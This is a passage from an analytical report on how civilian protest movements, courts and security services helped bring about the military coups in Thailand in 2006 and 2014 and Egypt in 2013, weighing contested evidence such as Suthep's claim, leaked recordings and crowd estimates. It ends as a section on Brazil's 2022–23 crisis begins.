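In July Prem put on his uniform and told army cadets that soldiers belonged to the king and the country, and that a government was only the jockey, not the owner. Every officer who heard about the speech could tell which side the army's most influential patron was on. Potential plotters probably learned more from it than from the crowds about what their colleagues would accept. Shortly after the speech, Sonthi moved 129 mid-level officers, which weakened Thaksin's supporters, while rumors spread that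 Thaksin would move Sonthi himself to a powerless job.

The army seized power on September 19, while Thaksin was at the United Nations in New York. The PAD had planned a major rally for the next day, and Sonthi later said that he had acted to prevent a violent clash there. He may have sincerely feared one, as rumors of a crackdown were widespread. But he had been less clear the day after the coup, when he told foreign diplomats that his reasons included corruption, social division and offenses to the monarch, then said that Thaksin "had not done anything legally incorrect".

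The king and queen received the coup's leaders late that night, and the public soon saw a photograph of the meeting. Thaksin reportedly dropped a plan to fight back when he learned that they had met. The photograph doesn't show that the king knew of the plot in advance, and Sonthi insisted that the palace had summoned him. But any officer still undecided could infer from the photograph that the coup had probably succeeded.

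There is little evidence of contact between the PAD's leaders and the plotters. Chamlong had once belonged to a political faction of army officers, so he presumably knew which officers to contact, but Panduprasert's account of the coup does not mention him or Sondhi approaching the generals. Panduprasert does report that Pridiyathorn Devakula, a central banker who became finance minister after the coup, told the US ambassador that the military had invited him beforehand to join the new government.

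*Military Coup and Democracy in Thailand* (Charoensin-o-larn, 2007) quotes an interview in which Sonthi said he had "received calls for the coup from many people". He didn't say whether they were civilians or fellow officers, and a general who has just overthrown an elected government has a strong motive to make such a claim.

Civilians helped to consolidate the coup much more openly. People in Bangkok gave soldiers flowers and food and posed for pictures with the tanks. Members of the PAD and other anti-Thaksin groups took seats in the legislature that the junta appointed. Charoensin-o-larn calls the PAD's protests an "invitation to the army", which seems a fair description of their effect, although the PAD had actually addressed its invitation to the king, who declined it.

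### From one coup to the next

The generals wrote a new constitution that gave more power to judges and to appointed senators, then allowed an election in December 2007, which Thaksin's allies won. In 2008 the PAD returned to the streets and shut down Bangkok's airports. The Constitutional Court removed two prime ministers that year and dissolved the ruling party.

Three generals, including Prayuth Chan-ocha, then reportedly persuaded a faction of Thaksin's party to defect. The defection allowed Abhisit Vejjajiva, the Democrats' leader, to become prime minister without winning an election. His deputy was Suthep Thaugsuban, a veteran Democrat from the south.

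In 2010 Thaksin's supporters, known as the Red Shirts, occupied parts of Bangkok to demand an election. Suthep ran the emergency center in charge of the response, and Prayuth was among the senior officers who favored a hard line. More than 90 people died, most of them unarmed protesters. Prayuth became army chief that October.

Yingluck's party won 265 of the 500 seats in the next election, in July 2011, and she became prime minister. The Democrats had not won a general election since 1992. Their leaders, frustrated by their weakness in parliament, decided in 2012 to apply pressure from outside it. For more than a year, the protests they and their allies organized drew smaller crowds than those of 2006.

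Yingluck's party gave them their opportunity on November 1, 2013, when the lower house passed its bill granting amnesty for almost all cases arising from the political conflict since 2004. The bill would have let Thaksin return from exile without serving a sentence for abuse of power. Suthep led protests against it, even though it would also have ended the murder cases against him and Abhisit over the 2010 crackdown. Many Red Shirts opposed it too, because it would have protected the people responsible for killing their friends.

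The government gave up the bill within a week. By then Suthep was leading a mass movement, and he changed its aim to removing the government.

### Creating a political vacuum

On November 29 the protesters formed the People's Democratic Reform Committee (PDRC), with Suthep as its secretary-general. Its slogan was "reform before election". It wanted an appointed assembly of 400 people, 100 of them nominated by the PDRC, to reform the country for up to two years before the next election.

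The PDRC argued that vote buying and populist spending had corrupted the elections that Yingluck's party won, and that corruption in office had destroyed any legitimacy the party had left. Its best example was the government's scheme to buy rice from farmers above the market price, which had lost about $9.9 billion by June 2014. Some PDRC supporters went further, arguing that poorly informed people shouldn't have an equal vote.

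The movement revived Article 7 despite the king's answer in 2006. A former Democrat member of parliament told International Crisis Group that the article applied this time because there was "a real political vacuum". The movement's supporters were open about trying to create one. Banjerd Singkaneti, a law dean who backed the PDRC, said a vacuum would result if the government resigned and refused to act as caretaker, so the movement was pushing opinion in that direction. Suthep said they needed "to break the law a little bit".

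Yingluck dissolved parliament on December 9 and called an election for February 2. The Democrats, whose members had just resigned from parliament, announced a boycott, and the PDRC vowed to stop the vote. In January it blocked major roads and intersections in what it called the Bangkok shutdown. Its supporters attacked the candidate registration site, besieged polling stations and broke into a building where workers were printing ballot papers.

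The protesters kept parliament from opening by disrupting the vote in a small part of the country. On election day, 488 of Bangkok's 6,246 polling stations, about 8 percent, were closed, and 28 southern constituencies held no vote. Parliament needed 95 percent of its seats filled to open, and losing those 28 left about 94 percent. As in 2006, an opposition too weak to win the election kept it from being completed.

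Decisions by the Election Commission and the courts further weakened the government. The commission had wanted to delay the election, and afterward it refused to set dates for the constituencies that had not voted. A civil court took away most of the government's emergency powers over the protests. On March 21 the Constitutional Court annulled the election because it hadn't taken place everywhere on the same day, without mentioning the people who had prevented that. On May 7 the court removed Yingluck and nine ministers from office over the 2011 transfer of a security official.

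The remaining ministers stayed on as caretakers and asked for a new election. The PDRC still didn't quite have its vacuum.

Between November 30 and May 15, the violence killed at least 28 people and injured 827. Protesters were both victims and perpetrators. Grenade attacks on PDRC rallies and marches in January and February killed eight people. On the day before the election, a gunman hiding his rifle in a corn-seed bag fired at Red Shirts who had come to break a blockade of ballot papers. The PDRC treated this "popcorn gunman" as a hero. The deaths, whoever caused them, made the army's later case for intervention more convincing.

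### Martial law and the coup of May 22

Prayuth's statements about a coup varied over these months. In December he refused to rule one out, and in February he said on television that military intervention was the wrong answer. In early April he said that if soldiers came out this time, they "definitely won't go back". On May 10 he again said that a coup would solve nothing. The army had been placing bunkers around Bangkok since March.

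At three in the morning on May 20, Prayuth declared martial law, apparently without warning the government, and said this was not a coup. Panduprasert says the constitution didn't allow an army chief to declare martial law on his own. Prayuth then summoned the PDRC, the Democrats, the Red Shirts, the ruling party and senior officials to negotiate.

At the second meeting, on May 22, Prayuth asked the caretaker justice minister whether the cabinet would resign to make way for an appointed government. When the minister said no, Prayuth replied that further discussion was pointless and added, "I'm sorry, but I must seize power." Some people in the room thought he was joking.

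He was asking the minister for what the PDRC had been demanding since December. If the minister had agreed, the army would have brought in an appointed government without openly seizing power.

### Suthep's claim

A month after the coup, Suthep spoke to almost 100 supporters at a fundraising dinner in a Bangkok club. According to the Bangkok Post (2014), he said he had consulted Prayuth since the violence of 2010 on how to root out the "Thaksin regime", and that the two chatted regularly on Line, a messaging app. He also said that before martial law Prayuth had told him, "Khun Suthep and your masses of PDRC supporters are too exhausted," and that it was now the army's duty to take over.

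Prayuth replied, "It is not true," according to The Star. In Khaosod English's *Suthep's Claim of Army-PCAD Conspiracy Dismissed By Junta*, a junta spokesman insists that Prayuth and Suthep had no private talks or communication at all, and that Prayuth couldn't have been plotting because the army operates within the law. The second argument is hard to take seriously because the junta had just abolished most of the constitution.

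Both men had reasons to distort the truth. Suthep was raising money from people who had spent six months on the streets, and would have wanted them to feel they had shared in a victory. Prayuth had justified the coup as the act of a neutral army separating two sides. The claim also rests on a single occasion, and Time's *A Yellow Shirt Leader Says the Thai Coup Was Planned in 2010* repeats the Bangkok Post's report without adding independent evidence.

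Suthep and Prayuth very likely had some contact in 2010, because Suthep was directing the response to the Red Shirts and Prayuth was helping to carry it out. But Time's headline goes beyond what Suthep reportedly said. His own party was in government in 2010, so there was no Thaksin government to overthrow. Two men who wanted to end Thaksin's influence could have been discussing court cases, constitutional changes or how to win the next election.

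The remark about exhaustion matters more. If Prayuth made it, he told the leader of one side that the army would finish that side's work, while telling the public that he was neutral. Suthep would also have had good reason to keep the protests going until the army was ready. But the remark wouldn't prove that Prayuth had asked for the protests or decided on a coup before they began. It also wouldn't show whether Suthep influenced him or merely heard about a decision he had already made.

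In a 2015 interview with a South Korean newspaper, quoted in Political Prisoners in Thailand's *Thaksin's 112 case and judicial flexibility* (2026), Thaksin said that privy councilors had made Suthep "come out" and then had the military help him. Prosecutors charged Thaksin with insulting the monarchy over these remarks. An appeals court upheld his acquittal on December 2, 2026, because the evidence didn't show he meant people to understand his words as referring to the king, according to Xinhua's *Thai appeals court upholds former PM Thaksin's acquittal in royal insult case* (2026). The ruling is not evidence for or against his claim about the privy councilors.

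### Who made the deadlock

In both 2006 and 2014, the generals said they had stepped in to break a deadlock. But an election was due within weeks of the first coup, and the caretaker government was asking for one at the time of the second. Elections offered a way out of the crisis, but the opposition refused it because it expected to lose.

In 2014 the protest leaders created this situation deliberately. They said so in advance, and Banjerd explained the vacuum more than five months before the coup. It is less clear that they all wanted soldiers to fill the vacuum. PDRC leaders usually said they opposed a coup and that their own people's council would take power. One activist told International Crisis Group in February that the courts and independent agencies would bring Yingluck down.

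Panduprasert doubts that they meant it, arguing that their reform plans were so vague that the real aim must have been to cause chaos so that someone else, probably the army, would step in. That goes a bit far, because political movements often sincerely believe in bad plans. But Suthep, a former deputy prime minister who knew the army well, must have realized that a country without a parliament or a functioning government would probably end up under military rule.

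The evidence that officers encouraged the deadlock is weaker, and none of it shows that generals were directing the protests. The army let protesters occupy ministries and block polling stations, which made the PDRC's strategy possible. In January police arrested three armed navy men at a protest site, whose commander said they were investigating drug cases. Panduprasert notes that the protests looked well funded by influential people. Suthep put their cost over six months at 1.4 billion baht ($43 million). He said that 400 million baht came from the leaders' families and allies and the rest from supporters' donations.

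The army also waited almost seven months. The political scientist Duncan McCargo reads the delay as reluctance. Panduprasert adds that the generals had learned from the 2006 coup and wanted to be sure of success. A serving officer told him that the 2006 coup had been badly planned and had come close to a firefight with troops loyal to Thaksin. Waiting would have made sense whether the generals were reluctant or plotting carefully, since each court ruling left the government less able to resist.

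The same officer said he had initially agreed to support Yingluck's government, but turned against it in late 2013 over corruption in the rice scheme and began to advocate a coup. The protesters, who were making the same accusations every night, may have influenced him, or he may simply have been reacting to the scheme's losses.

Most likely, protest leaders created the 2014 deadlock, judges and election officials completed it, and military officers let it worsen until they could use it. If Suthep told the truth, officers probably also encouraged it, at least toward the end.

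The protesters mattered less in 2006 than in 2014. The opposition parties' boycott left parliament incomplete, but the king and the courts had already arranged a way to fix that. The generals acted when Thaksin was threatening their control of promotions. The planned PAD rally gave them a public justification, and without the PAD they would have found it much harder to present the coup as a rescue.

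Royal approval was also less important in the second coup. In 2006 the plotters hid their plan from the supreme commander, who had ties to Thaksin's family, and the night audience at the palace helped decide the outcome. In 2014 the army chief, Prayuth, led the coup himself, and the heads of the other services and the police joined him on the junta, so he had much less of a coordination problem than Sonthi. The king endorsed the coup four days later at a ceremony that no member of the royal family attended.

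### Why the second junta stayed

The 2006 junta appointed Surayud Chulanont, a retired general and privy councilor, as prime minister. His government lasted about 16 months, and Thaksin's allies won the next election. Many of Thaksin's critics felt that the generals had wasted their chance, and Sonthi later regretted not becoming prime minister.

Prayuth didn't repeat this. His appointed legislature, half of whose first members were serving or retired officers, unanimously made him prime minister in August 2014. An interim constitution legalized anything the junta thought necessary for reconciliation, reform or public order.

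The junta also suppressed opposition more thoroughly. By November 7 it had summoned at least 630 people for detention. About 65 percent of them were Red Shirts or members of Yingluck's party, and 8 percent belonged to the PDRC or the Democrats. These figures suggest that the army was not neutral between the two sides.

The Red Shirts had been rallying on the edge of Bangkok in support of the government for about six weeks, but they hardly resisted the coup. Panduprasert considers whether Thaksin had made a secret deal with the generals to protect his family's business interests. Prawit Wongsuwan, Prayuth's mentor and a leading member of the junta, had once been on good terms with Thaksin. Panduprasert is cautious about this theory, as we should be. Hundreds of people were detained and some Red Shirt leaders were in exile, so fear may be enough to explain why the Red Shirts resisted so little.

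The two protest movements had also made different demands. The PAD wanted Thaksin removed, which the army could do overnight. The PDRC wanted elections suspended until the country had been reformed, which gave a junta a reason to stay indefinitely. Prayuth's government adopted the language of reform, appointed a reform council and argued that a quick return to civilian rule would restart the conflict. The interim constitution required the next one to include mechanisms against corruption and harmful populist policies, much as the PDRC had wanted.

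The royal succession may have given the generals another reason to stay in power. King Bhumibol was old and ill, and International Crisis Group thought the approaching succession made the conflict more urgent. He died in October 2016, while the junta still ruled. Two months earlier, voters had approved a new constitution in a referendum, after the authorities had arrested and harassed its critics. The junta had pushed for a wholly appointed Senate for the first five years, to keep some control after elections resumed.

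The next general election took place in March 2019, almost five years after the coup, and Prayuth remained prime minister after the election. As described earlier, a coup is worth more to a politician if the army is likely to leave soon. A politician who expected the army to leave as quickly as it had after the 2006 coup would have been wrong.

### Trials and amnesty

The courts eventually punished the PDRC's leaders, even though Prayuth was still in office. In February 2021 the Criminal Court sentenced Suthep to five years in prison. TNA's *PDRC Leaders Jailed for Attempts to Oust Yingluck* reports that the court convicted him and more than twenty others of offenses including inciting strikes, trespassing on government property and obstructing an election, but acquitted them of treason. Those sentenced included serving ministers in Prayuth's cabinet. Suthep wrote afterward that the leaders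 still held to their ideals of serving "the nation, religion and king", according to Rappler.

In June 2024 an appeals court upheld the convictions but cut his sentence to one year, treating the whole campaign as a single offense (The Star, *Suthep, Thavorn’s convictions upheld but prison term reduced to one year*, 2024). Thai PBS World's *Appeals Court reduces jail terms of 18 PDRC core members* reports that the 18 convicted leaders had escaped the sedition and terrorism charges because the judges found that the protesters had not resorted to violence.

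These verdicts dealt with what the protesters did in the streets and at polling stations, and didn't settle whether Suthep had coordinated with the army. The interim constitution had already given the junta's members and anyone carrying out its orders an amnesty for past and future acts, so Prayuth faced no comparable trial over the coup.

Thaksin came home in 2023, when his party was leading a coalition government. A court later ruled that he had wrongly stayed in a hospital to avoid prison, and he then served about eight months. He left on parole in May 2026 and received a royal pardon in June.

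The case against 39 PDRC leaders, who had led mass protests in Bangkok in 2013 to stop an amnesty for Thaksin, was still open in October 2026. On October 12, the Criminal Court postponed its order because prosecutors and defendants had asked the Supreme Court to apply a new amnesty law, according to Bangkokbiznews' *เลื่อนฟังคำสั่งคดี 39 กปปส. หลังยื่นฎีกาขอนิรโทษกรรมตาม กม.ใหม่* (2026).

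## Egypt, 2013

The evidence that Thai officers encouraged the protests of 2014 is mainly what one man said at a fundraising dinner. There is much more evidence that Egypt's security services encouraged the protests of 2013. On July 3 of that year, General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, the defense minister, removed Mohamed Morsi, the country's first freely elected president, three days after enormous protests against him. Uniformed policemen had marched in those protests, but a great many Egyptians also had their own reasons for wanting Morsi gone.

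### How Morsi lost his allies

In February 2011, mass protests ended Hosni Mubarak's three decades in power. A council of generals took over and promised elections. The Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that Mubarak's police had harshly repressed, had joined the uprising but soon left the streets to prepare for the vote.

Ketchley (2014), in *Contentious Politics and the 25th January Egyptian Revolution*, traces Morsi's later isolation to the Muslim Brotherhood's decision to stay away from protests in November 2011. Police killed protesters near the Interior Ministry who wanted the generals to hand over power at once. The Brotherhood stayed away because it feared that more violence would delay the elections, and it used its strength in the streets to bargain with the generals over the timetable. Islamist parties then won the elections, but many secular activists never forgave the Brotherhood.

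Mohamed Morsi, the Muslim Brotherhood's candidate, won the presidency in June 2012 with about 13 million votes to 12 million for Ahmed Shafik, Mubarak's last prime minister. Days before the runoff, the Supreme Constitutional Court had dissolved the lower house of the new parliament. Morsi offered senior posts to prominent secular politicians, including the liberal Mohamed ElBaradei, who turned him down. He ended up relying on other Islamists, and his critics attacked him for it.

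By November Morsi expected the judges to dissolve the upper house and the assembly writing the constitution too. On November 22 he issued a decree that barred the courts from reviewing his decisions. His fear was reasonable, given what the judges had already done, but the decree gave him nearly absolute power. He withdrew it within weeks and pressed ahead with a constitution that suited hardline Islamists and left the army's secret budget alone. More than two thirds of the electorate did not vote in the referendum, according to MERIP's *Rays of Hope in Egypt* (2013). In December, his supporters confronted a sit-in outside the presidential palace, and 11 people died in the fighting, eight of them members of the Brotherhood.

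Baheyya points out in *Fashioning a Coup* that the opposition to Morsi began before the decree, though people often date it from then. On October 12 a large crowd in Tahrir Square, in central Cairo, denounced his first hundred days, and attackers burned the Brotherhood's party headquarters in the city of Mahalla. The decree then greatly enlarged the movement.

The opposition had few other outlets. The constitutional court refused to approve an election law, so there was no parliamentary campaign. Non-Islamists had also done badly in the previous elections and had little confidence of doing better. Both of Kinney's conditions for turning to soldiers were present, though in Egypt judges had helped to block the parliamentary election.

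### The Tamarod petition

In April 2013 a group of young activists launched Tamarod ("rebellion"), a petition campaign asking Morsi to step down. Some of the activists had belonged to the youth wing of Kefaya, a movement founded in 2004 to protest against Mubarak.

Cole (2013), in *Biggest Demonstrations in Egyptian History*, explains that the petition's organizers set a target of 15 million signatures to exceed the number of votes Morsi had won. Mahmoud Badr, one of the leaders, later announced 22 million. That was the movement's own count, and the petition wasn't comparable to an election because nobody could sign it in Morsi's favor. But the campaign did reach people. When Cole was in Egypt in early June, he found the forms everywhere and had several pressed on him.

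Surveys reviewed in *Popular Politics in Egypt* (Williamson 2021) suggest that the discontent was genuine. In April 2013, fewer Egyptians thought their country was democratic than in June 2011, even though it had held free parliamentary and presidential elections in between. Many believed the Brotherhood was using elections to build a new dictatorship. People who believed this could support removing Morsi and still think of themselves as democrats.

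Egyptians who opposed political Islam also began to think democracy less suitable for their country after the Brotherhood won, especially around Cairo, where they had expected their own candidates to do well. The share of Egyptians who strongly supported the army's right to intervene in politics rose by more than 20 percentage points between 2011 and 2014. The 2014 survey came after the coup, so part of that rise may reflect a year of army propaganda.

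### Who helped the protesters

Williamson describes the June 30 protests as "supported if not orchestrated" by the army and security forces. There is much better evidence that they supported the protests than that they orchestrated them.

Ketchley's thesis collects what journalists had learned by 2014 about Tamarod's secret contacts with the state. Senior officials in the Interior Ministry and elsewhere in the state told reporters that Tamarod's leaders had links to the General Intelligence Service. Several former members, including two founders, recalled regular meetings before June 30 with retired officers and old-regime figures, who acted as go-betweens for state security and the army's leadership. Ahmed Maher, a founder of the April 6 youth movement, said that State Security asked him in February 2013 to lead protests against Morsi. He refused, and believes the Interior Ministry then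 cultivated Tamarod.

Each of these witnesses may have had a motive to distort the story. Officials may exaggerate how clever they were, and activists who have left a movement may want to explain why. Maher made his claim in 2014, while imprisoned by the new government. But people who were pleased with the operation and people who felt used by it gave similar accounts, which makes some contact very likely. Ketchley reserves judgment on how extensive the links were and how much they shaped the movement.

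Tamarod also had wealthy backers. Naguib Sawiris, a billionaire whose family business was in a tax dispute worth more than $1 billion with Morsi's government, gave it significant support. After the coup he stopped paying the tax settlement and appealed it.

The police openly opposed the president. FPRI's *Playing with Fire* (2014) reports that officers signed the petition, encouraged others to sign, and chanted against the Brotherhood's leader at their own club. On June 30, uniformed officers led a march from the Police Officers' Club in Giza to Tahrir Square, calling on the army to remove the president. Ketchley's *Egypt in a Time of Revolution* records their chant, "The police and the people are one hand." Two and a half years earlier, protesters in the same cities had burned dozens of police stations.

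### Police who stood aside

Between June 18 and July 3, attackers gutted 38 regional headquarters and offices of the Brotherhood and its party, by Ketchley's count. He also describes three earlier fires, one in December 2012 and two in January 2013, which bring the total to 41. Of the 38 attacks on his dated list, 32 took place in the four days from June 28 to July 1. The list includes the party's office in Baltim twice on the same day, so the true number may be slightly lower.

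The Brotherhood noted that the police rarely intervened. It blamed the attacks on former members of Mubarak's party and saw the attacks as part of a campaign to destabilize the government. Ketchley is less certain who was responsible. He finds some evidence that angry residents took part in the earlier attacks, and in Ismailia, where the first of the three fires took place, people paraded effigies of Morsi through the streets that spring.

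A security service can support one side by standing aside. This takes no money and few written orders, and it can look like incompetence. It also shows everyone which side will be safe in the streets. People deciding whether to march on June 30 could see that the police weren't going to stop them, while Brotherhood members could see that they would get no police protection.

But police inaction doesn't prove there was a plan. Many policemen had hated the Brotherhood for years and had felt humiliated since 2011, so they may have stayed in their stations without instructions. In the months before June 30, the police also largely abandoned their ordinary duties. Drivers lined up for gasoline, and there were long power cuts and water shortages. Carnegie Endowment (2013) cites New York Times reporting that the army and Mubarak's supporters may have created the fuel shortage. But Egypt was also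 short of foreign currency and had an inexperienced government, and nobody has shown how much of the hardship was deliberate.

### Money from the Emirates

Chatham House notes that the rulers of the United Arab Emirates feared the Brotherhood would entrench itself in Egypt. That fear gave them a motive to help its opponents. The claim that they paid for the protests is based on leaked recordings.

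In the first half of 2015, Mekameleen, a pro-Brotherhood television channel based in Turkey, broadcast what it said were calls from Sisi's office. Bahgat's *New leaks allege UAE involvement in Egyptian military fund* describes the crucial call. In it, Abbas Kamel, who ran Sisi's office, apparently tells General Sedki Sobhi that "they" need 200,000 Egyptian pounds (less than $30,000) from Tamarod's account the next day, and that the Emirati share has already been sent.

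If the recording is genuine, it suggests that senior officers had access to the account of Tamarod, a supposedly independent protest movement. But it doesn't show that the Emirates paid for the June 30 protests. Only Kamel's side is audible, and nothing in the call dates it. Another call in the same batch concerns a proposed meeting with Nabil Fahmy, who became foreign minister only after the coup. If the Tamarod call comes from the same period, the money may have paid for something Tamarod did after Morsi's removal.

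Lawyers for Morsi's side sent some of the recordings to J P French Associates, a British forensic laboratory. For its first report, the laboratory compared a voice on the recordings with public statements by General Mamdouh Shahin, the army's legal adviser, and found "strong support" for the view that he was the speaker, according to The Independent.

For a second report, the analysts compared a known recording of Sisi's voice with two segments, 38 and 41 seconds long. They assessed how similar the voices were and how unusual the shared features were, because a match on common features is weak evidence. They found "moderately strong support" that the speaker was Sisi, and no sign that anyone had assembled the conversations from many fragments, according to Middle East Eye's *Audio forensics experts authenticate Sisi's voice on leaked tapes*.

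Neither test covered the Tamarod call. In the segments Middle East Eye describes, officers discuss how to get billions from the Gulf states into army accounts. The test results make it more likely that Mekameleen had a real source in Sisi's office, which gives the other recordings some credibility. But a forger could also release a fake call alongside genuine recordings to make it more believable. The Daily Beast's *Recordings Show UAE Backed Morsi Ousting* states that the recordings on Emirati funding could not be authenticated, despite its confident headline.

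Sisi called the tapes fabricated. The army's spokesman declined to comment on the Tamarod call. Ibrahim Mahlab, the prime minister, said of earlier leaks that nobody in Egypt believed the Brotherhood's channels. Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Mohammed bin Zayed, said that no malevolent attempt would harm relations with Egypt, but did not say whether the recordings were real. Middle East Eye reports that Sisi telephoned Gulf leaders and sent his ambassador to apologize to the Saudi crown prince. The apology suggests that the tapes were real, though Sisi may have only wanted to calm an important donor.

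Emirati funding of Tamarod is therefore plausible but unproven. No investigators with access to official files have examined it, whereas a Senate committee with such access examined American funding in Chile. The Gulf states' aid after the coup was much larger and is much better documented. In another leaked conversation, Sisi and Kamel put aid from Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the Emirates at $39.5 billion between July 2013 and December 2014, almost twice the announced amount. Even the announced amount was enough to keep the new government solvent while it established itself.

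### From June 30 to July 3

The protests took place on the first anniversary of Morsi's inauguration. Crowds filled Tahrir Square and the streets around the presidential palace, and people marched in the Suez Canal cities, the Nile Delta and the more conservative south. Their unifying slogan was *irhal*, or "get out". The protesters had no agreed plan for what should follow, which MERIP's *Egypt in Year Three* (2013) calls "effectively an open invitation" to the army.

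Many protesters were happy to see the army respond. Military helicopters flew low over Cairo for days, and *In Tahrir Square*, an eyewitness account in the London Review of Books, describes thousands of people cheering at the sight. They chanted that the army and the people were one hand, a slogan from 2011.

On July 1 the army gave the country's politicians 48 hours to meet the people's demands and said it would otherwise impose its own plan. The ultimatum nominally called for compromise, but it gave Morsi's opponents no reason to bargain, since they only had to wait two days. Morsi answered that he was the legitimate president and would stay.

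On the evening of July 3, armored vehicles cut off a protest by Morsi's supporters about two and a half hours before Sisi appeared on television, according to MERIP's *Whither Egypt's Democracy* (2013). Sisi then suspended the constitution and promised new elections, and the head of the constitutional court became interim president. These events meet this report's definition of a successful coup.

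### Counting the crowd

Turnout figures for June 30 spread almost immediately. AWR's *The day after June 30* (2013), a newsletter sent from Cairo the next day, reported that some people put turnout at 14 to 17 million and others at 33 million, but that no accurate count existed. In the United States, Democracy Now!'s *Sharif Abdel Kouddous* repeated a figure "as high as 17 million". A retired Egyptian general told CNN that 33 million people were in the streets.

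The figure of 33 million protesters is very hard to believe. Morsi and Shafik together won about 25 million votes in 2012, so far more people would have to have marched against Morsi than had voted for the two candidates combined. A tightly packed crowd has about four people per square meter. At that density, 33 million people would fill more than eight square kilometers, and 14 million would fill three and a half.

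The usual way to estimate the size of a crowd is to lay a grid over an aerial photograph, count the people in one square and multiply by the number of squares. Honest estimates still vary, because density differs across the crowd and people come and go. BBC's *Counting crowds*, prompted by the Egyptian claims, notes that estimates for the 2011 British royal wedding ranged from 500,000 to a million.

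Ketchley estimated in the Washington Post that a little over one million people joined more than 140 protests on June 30. He added up the sizes of individual protests rather than starting with a national estimate. This kind of count relies on what sociologists call an event catalogue, a list of protests drawn from a fixed set of reports, with each protest's date, place and size recorded in the same way.

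In his thesis, Ketchley listed 2,685 protests against the coup, using reports from the Brotherhood's party newspaper. He compared a random sample of the reports with videos and live streams and found them highly accurate, although the newspaper had missed some protests.

A catalogue can miss small marches, and it depends on the accuracy of the crowd sizes in the reports it uses, so the true figure for June 30 could well be higher than Ketchley's. But his total implies an average of roughly 7,000 people per protest. The average across 140 protests would have to be 100,000 to reach 14 million, and about 236,000 to reach 33 million. A few dozen missed village marches wouldn't account for that difference.

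A million people is still an extraordinary turnout, and it was enough for the protesters to show that Morsi was in trouble. The officers needed a larger number because Morsi's claim to office rested on 13 million votes. A crowd of 33 million seems to outweigh those votes in a way that one million doesn't, and it lets a general present himself as carrying out a decision the nation has already made. The figure may also have discouraged officers who doubted the coup from resisting it.

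Sisi told the army in July that it had acted at the people's insistence, according to *Sisi and the Army Since the Coup* (2013), a post on the Middle East Journal editor's blog. On July 24 he openly called for the next protest himself, asking Egyptians to fill the streets again two days later to give him a mandate to confront violence and terrorism.

The new authorities also made crowds of Morsi's supporters harder to see. Time (2013) reported that one of their first acts was to order a television blackout of a huge pro-Morsi rally. Helicopters dropped flags on the anti-Morsi demonstrators in Tahrir Square but not on Morsi's supporters across the city. By Ketchley's count, more than 700,000 people protested against the coup on July 19. That number comes from the Brotherhood's newspaper, so we shouldn't compare it too precisely with his total for June 30, but the two crowds seem to have been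 broadly similar in size.

### Did the army answer a popular demand?

Supporters of the coup say it answered a popular demand for Morsi's removal, and they have a good case that the demand was real. Opposition to Morsi was broad, many protesters welcomed the army, and Egypt had no working lower house that could have removed him. Common Dreams' *Egypt's Revocouption* (2013) argues that the events were both a popular uprising and a military coup, and that calling them only a coup by a handful of officers leaves out the millions who marched. Sisi also stayed popular for some time. In October 2016, researchers using a method designed to get honest answers to sensitive questions found that 58 percent of Egyptians viewed him favorably.

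The evidence of covert help doesn't refute this. Intelligence officers can introduce activists to donors and keep the police out of their way, but they can't easily make a million people march for a cause they dislike. The security services seem to have found a real movement and made it larger, safer and better funded.

The demand is a less convincing explanation of why the army acted. Protesters in Cairo were calling for early elections, and the army could have pressed Morsi to hold them without taking power. The generals also had their own quarrels with him. He had tried to sideline the army in large projects, including the development of the Suez Canal zone, according to Carnegie Endowment (2015). He had also failed to support its plans against armed jihadists in the Sinai and had listened without objecting to speeches urging jihad in Syria.

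Sisi probably didn't intend a coup from the start. Morsi had appointed him in August 2012, and FPRI describes him as at first seeking a way for the army to coexist with the new president. *Egypt in Year Three* says the generals clearly expected the June 30 protests. Most likely, they lost patience with Morsi in the months after Sisi's appointment, noticed that a protest movement might do much to remove him, and let their colleagues in the security services help it.

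### The civilians beside Sisi

When Sisi announced the coup, he appeared with ElBaradei, Badr of Tamarod, the Coptic pope and the head of al-Azhar, Egypt's leading Islamic institution. A representative of the Nour Party, the largest Salafi party, was also there, which made it harder to describe the coup as an attack on Islam.

This was the clearest case of civilian consolidation. ElBaradei, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, became vice president and told CNN that the army had carried out a "recall" of Morsi rather than a coup. A recall is a vote by citizens to remove an official before their term ends, and Egypt hadn't held one. But because ElBaradei said it, the word helped the army's case abroad much more than anything a general could have said.

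Many of these civilians seem to have expected a short interruption followed by a fairer transition to democracy, but they had little means of enforcing this. In 2011 they could threaten the generals with more protest, but only because the Brotherhood and the secular movements could fill the squares together. By July 2013 the Brotherhood's supporters were camped outside a mosque in eastern Cairo, demanding Morsi's return.

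### Rabaa and afterward

Morsi's supporters had occupied the square beside the Rabaa al-Adawiya mosque on June 28. Members of the Brotherhood studied past coups, including Chile's, and shared a documentary about the failed coup against Hugo Chávez in Venezuela. They hoped protest would persuade part of the army to change sides, but prepared for a crackdown like the one in 1954, when Nasser crushed the movement.

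On July 8 soldiers killed 67 people at a sit-in outside an officers' club where protesters thought the army was holding Morsi. On July 27, the day after the rallies Sisi had requested, police and soldiers attacked a march and killed more than a hundred people.

The army and police cleared Rabaa on August 14 with bulldozers and live ammunition. Ketchley writes in his book that they killed more than 900 people there and at least a thousand in total at the sit-ins they broke up that day. ElBaradei resigned within hours and soon left the country. One widely cited estimate puts the deaths in the year after the coup at more than 3,000 and the arrests at nearly 40,000.

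The government told Egyptians that the dead were violent terrorists. Williamson and a coauthor tested the effect of such claims in a survey experiment. People who read Egyptian media reports giving the security agencies' account of police killings became more willing to accept repression. Evidence from human rights groups counteracted this effect, but the government was shutting down the organizations and media that could provide such evidence.

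The military-backed government then turned on the people who had marched beside the police. A law passed in November 2013 criminalized unauthorized protest, and Ahmed Maher, a co-founder of the April 6 Youth Movement, was sentenced to three years in prison the next month. The Brotherhood invited secular activists to reunite with it against the army, but they didn't accept. In November 2013, protesters near Tahrir Square hung a banner rejecting the old regime, the army and the Brotherhood.

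Sisi won the presidency in May 2014 in an election that Williamson calls manipulated. POMED's *Sisi's Egypt Ten Years Since the Coup* (2023) observes that the democratic "reset" some of the coup's supporters had hoped for never came. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes continuing, systematic repression of dissent and civil society. Badr did better than most of his former allies and entered a compliant parliament in the 2015 elections.

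## Brazil, 2022 and 2023: a call the army did not answer

Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, a left-wing former president, narrowly beat President Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil's election of October 30, 2022. Bolsonaro's supporters camped outside barracks and asked soldiers to intervene. Bolsonaro discussed ways of staying in office with the heads of the army, navy and air force. By their own account, the army and air force chiefs refused, and Lula took office on January 1, 2023. A week later a crowd stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace, but the army still didn't move against Lula.

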